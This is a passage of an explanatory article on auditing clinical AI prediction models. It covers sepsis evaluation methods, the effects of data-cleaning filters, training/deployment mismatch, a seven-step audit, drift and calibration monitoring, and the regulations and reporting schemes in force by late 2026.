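On MIMIC-IV, matching lowered the fixed-horizon score by 0.14 with the same network and the same patients. The unmatched method evaluates patients without sepsis shortly before they leave intensive care, when most are stable and easy to recognize as low-risk. Matching moves the comparison to an earlier time, when they are harder to classify.

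Peak scores are biased in the other direction because a longer stay gives more chances for a high score. If the score of a patient without sepsis has a 2% chance of crossing the alert threshold each hour, independently, 33% of such patients will cross it in 20 hours and 70% in 60 hours. Longer stays therefore make patients without sepsis look sicker than they are.

The choice of evaluation method can change which model performs better. The neural network beat logistic regression in nearly every comparison at the six-hour horizon, but logistic regression did better in Berlin under fixed-horizon scoring without matching. Do and colleagues prefer continuous evaluation because it uses a new prediction every hour, as a monitoring system on a ward does.

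The continuous AUROC fell from 0.84 on MIMIC-IV to 0.67 in Berlin. The drop has several causes. The Berlin data lacked culture results, so the researchers inferred infection from at least three days of antibiotics. The network's inputs also included indicators for missing values, which can reflect one hospital's testing habits. The differences between scoring methods within Berlin do not depend on either problem.

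Alarm rates show the result more clearly than the AUROC. At a threshold that caught 80% of sepsis onsets, the network raised 0.55 alarms per hour for each Berlin patient without sepsis, compared with 0.25 in MIMIC-IV. Silencing repeat alarms for four hours reduced the Berlin rate to 0.14, which would still mean about 67 false alarms a day in a unit with 20 such patients.

### Whether cleaning the data helps

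Cleaning, the usual response to a faulty dataset, can change the problem that the model has to solve. *Beyond the Model* (Subedar, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) tested common filters one at a time, mainly on MIMIC-III. The study represented each admission as a grid of seven vital signs for each of the first 24 hours, or 168 cells. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, predicted whether the patient would die in hospital and whether intensive care would last more than three days. The researchers compared each filtered version with the unfiltered data over four repeats of five-fold cross-validation.

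Some filters removed impossible values, using deliberately wide limits. The heart rate filter, for example, accepted 1 to 600 beats per minute because a heart in ventricular fibrillation can reach 500.

| Heart rate | Values | Highest | Average | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 1,158,296 | 9,999,999 | 98.6 | 86 | 9,291.5 |
| Within limits | 1,157,789 | 459 | 90 | 86 | 24.4 |

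The filter removed 507 values, or 0.04%, and reduced the standard deviation by a factor of 380. Removing impossible values from all seven vital signs slightly lowered accuracy for long stays, but Subedar and colleagues still recommend it because a model that benefits from impossible values has learned something about broken sensors or typing errors.

Three stricter filters removed patients entirely: those with ten consecutive hours missing for any vital sign, those with two consecutive hours missing for every vital sign, and those with at least 10% of the grid empty. Monitoring gaps often occur because a patient is in surgery or being scanned, so these filters change which kinds of patients remain in the data. The 10% filter shifted the averages of most vital signs in opposite directions for patients who died and patients who survived.

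The paper gives contradictory accounts of how this affected the prediction of death. One passage reports that all three filters harmed it, while another reports that the 10% filter noticeably improved F1 by making the two groups easier to separate. The study is therefore good evidence that removing patients changes the task, but it doesn't reliably show whether prediction improves or worsens.

To flag filters that change the task, the researchers used McNemar's test, which looks only at the patients whom exactly one of two models classifies correctly. If b patients are right only without the filter and c only with it,

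χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

In a dataset of about 46,000 admissions, it is too strict to treat a p-value below 0.0001 as a sign that a filter has changed the underlying problem. With b = 1,000 and c = 1,200, χ² is 18.2 and p is about 0.00002, although accuracy has risen by only 0.4 percentage points. The size of the change and the kind of patients removed are better guides.

Results from a random forest also understate how much cleaning can help a neural network. A decision tree only compares a value with a cut-off, so a heart rate of 9,999,999 has the same effect as one of 300. In a network with standardized inputs, the same error squeezes all normal heart rates together, as happened with the creatinine results in the wrong unit.

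Cleaning also had mixed results in other experiments. Removing half the text from Stanford's notes hardly changed the accuracy of language models. On medical images with real label errors, most methods for handling wrong labels did worse than plain training. The masked autoencoder AID-MAE learned less when the gaps in a table were filled than when they were left empty. Cleaning seems safest when it corrects a known mistake, such as a wrong unit, and riskiest when it removes patients or fills in estimated values.

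### Training on cleaner data than the ward provides

A model trained on cleaned records can fail on raw ones. Suppose developers delete heart rates of zero from the training data because loose sensors produce them, but the live system still passes them to the model. In this model, each extra beat per minute adds 0.03 to the log-odds of death, and a patient with a heart rate of 120 has a predicted risk of 30%. If the sensor slips off and sends a zero, the log-odds fall by 3.6 and the predicted risk drops to 1.2%, which is too low to trigger an alert.

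The live system needs the same cleaning program as the training data, and a rule for handling values that the program rejects. Removing whole patients is harder to reproduce after deployment, because a hospital cannot refuse to assess someone whose chart has gaps. If developers drop such patients from training, they should keep them in the test set and report the model's results on them separately. If the model does badly on these patients, the system can withhold their scores and show staff the reason.

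### An audit in seven steps

The order matters, since a failure at an early step can make the later ones pointless.

1. **Provenance.** The team writes down who collected the data, where, when and why, and confirms it with the institution named. It looks for repeated rows, suspiciously few gaps and abrupt changes along the patient numbers. If nobody can confirm the source, the data are unsuitable for a clinical model.
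2. **Completeness by group.** An average can hide a gap. If a test result exists for 95% of 900 patients and 45% of another 100, overall completeness is still 90%. The team calculates it by site, month, age, sex and ethnicity.
3. **Plausibility limits.** Engineers record how many values and patients each limit removes, separately for patients with and without the outcome.
4. **Label review.** Clinicians review a random sample of labels, and the team drops any input that became available only after the moment of prediction.
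5. **Site-held-out tests.** The team trains on all sites but one, tests on the remaining site, and repeats this for every site. It reports the worst result beside the average, and does the same with the most recent year held out.
6. **Silent trial.** The model runs on live data, but staff do not see its predictions. Engineers compare the live inputs with what the research database later holds for the same patients, which exposes late results and broken connections. The trial continues until enough patients have had the outcome to choose a threshold.
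7. **Monitoring.** After launch, a named person watches the inputs, the calibration and the number of alerts, and has the authority to switch the model off.

The last step continues for as long as the model is in use. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that populations and measurement procedures vary between places and change over time, so one successful test cannot establish that a model works.

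Few developers complete all of these checks. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores, Machine Learning* appraised ten studies of appendicitis in children. Three reported external validation, three reported some measure of calibration, and none compared groups of patients. A small hospital may not have the staff for every step, but the first three need only the dataset, a few phone calls and some simple counts.

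### Measuring drift

A common statistic for changes in the inputs is the population stability index (PSI). Engineers divide an input into groups and compare each group's share in the training data, p, with its current share, q:

PSI = sum over all groups of (q − p) × ln(q / p)

By a rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 a large change. Here is an invented example for lactate:

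| Lactate | Training data | This month | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not measured | 60% | 30% | 0.208 |
| Normal | 25% | 52% | 0.198 |
| Raised | 15% | 18% | 0.005 |

The population stability index (PSI) is 0.41, so something has changed, probably the hospital's policy on who gets the test. The calculation must include a group for missing results because, among measured results alone, the share of normal values rose from 62.5% to 74.3%, which gives a PSI of only 0.06, too low to trigger a warning.

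Small samples produce false warnings. If a hospital compares 50 patients a month with a large training set, using ten groups, chance alone gives an average population stability index (PSI) of about 0.18. The PSI also cannot detect a change in what a lactate result means for a patient's risk, for example after a new treatment. The hospital needs data on patient outcomes to detect that change.

A simple calibration check compares the number of predicted events with the number that occurred. If the predicted risks of all patients in a quarter add up to 60 deaths and 42 patients die, the ratio of actual to predicted deaths is 0.70. A count of 42 could vary by chance by about 13 in either direction, so 60 is outside the plausible range and the model probably overestimates risk. However, a good model will also seem to overestimate risk if staff act on its alerts and save some of the patients.

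Outcomes arrive late, sometimes by months, while inputs and alerts are available the same day. A sudden rise in alerts is often the first visible sign of a fault, as it was at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Rules and reporting schemes

By late 2026 several laws, guidelines and voluntary schemes covered parts of such an audit.

| Scheme | What it covers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
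| EU AI Act | Quality, origin and possible biases of data for high-risk systems | Law since 2024; data duties for medical devices not yet in application |
| European Health Data Space | Access to health data for research, with quality labels for some datasets | Law since March 2025; most rules on reuse apply from March 2029 |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance | Data sources, separate test data, results by patient group, monitoring plans | Recommendations, set out in a January 2025 draft |
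| METRIC | 15 aspects of data quality for medical AI | Voluntary framework from 2024 |
| STANDING Together | 29 recommendations on documenting and using health datasets | Voluntary, published in December 2024 |
| ECRI's Problem Reporting Network | Errors and near misses with AI in patient care | Voluntary; expanded to AI in August 2026 |

The AI Act requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. These requirements were originally due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to as late as August 2028. The Health Data Space will require datasets collected with public funding to carry a label describing their documentation, technical quality and coverage. Such a label would have exposed the problems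 with the two Kaggle tables, but the duty applies only to institutions that hold health data and doesn't cover anonymous users of a website.

The FDA's guidance, draft or final, does not bind manufacturers, but it describes what reviewers expect to see in an application. Researchers at Germany's national metrology institute developed METRIC, which sorts its 15 aspects of data quality into five groups: measurement process, timeliness, representativeness, informativeness and consistency. It adds questions that matter for training to the older dimensions of data quality, such as whether a dataset includes the kinds of patients the model will be used for. STANDING Together focuses on groups that datasets leave out or describe badly, and asks both those who publish a dataset and those who use it to report these gaps.

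ECRI, a nonprofit patient safety organization, asks American clinicians and hospitals to report malfunctions and near misses involving deployed AI tools. Its reporting network has taken confidential reports free of charge since 1972, and its experts investigate them, according to AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care*. In a survey of 124 safety and quality leaders, nearly a third had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These figures are shares of respondents, so they do not measure how often the tools fail.

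### Protection or paperwork

The provenance study is the best argument for such rules. Journals would have stopped 125 articles if they had required answers to nine basic questions, and editors later retracted some of those articles because that information was missing. Researchers can meet such requirements when their field expects them to. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments* found that nearly all of 36 studies reported where their data came from. Supporters of tighter regulation also point out that little testing takes place without it. In Future Medicine's *Predictive Health Models*, Joseph Alderman, who led the STANDING Together recommendations, observes that very few models have been rigorously tested in real-world conditions.

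Sceptics of dataset checks can cite much of the same evidence. A checklist records only whether authors answered a question, so the stroke articles that named contradictory sources still counted as having answered it. The 36 sepsis studies reported the origins of their data well, but only one considered health inequalities and fewer than half described how the training and test data differed. Copyright law, rather than a dataset check, finally led to the removal of the celebrity photographs.

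Voluntary reporting depends on someone noticing the error. A nurse may report an absurd summary, but a patient whom a sepsis model missed looks like any other patient who got worse. ECRI ranks the failure to recognize and report harm fifth among its top ten safety concerns for 2026.

The sceptics are right about rules that only require developers to complete a form. Requirements are more useful when they let an outsider repeat a check, for example by making developers name an institution that can confirm the data, release the cleaning program, or give results for every site. These requirements cost developers more. Hospitals can demand them in purchasing contracts without waiting for 2028. No study described here has compared patients' outcomes before and after such a rule took effect, so the size of the benefit is still a matter of judgement.
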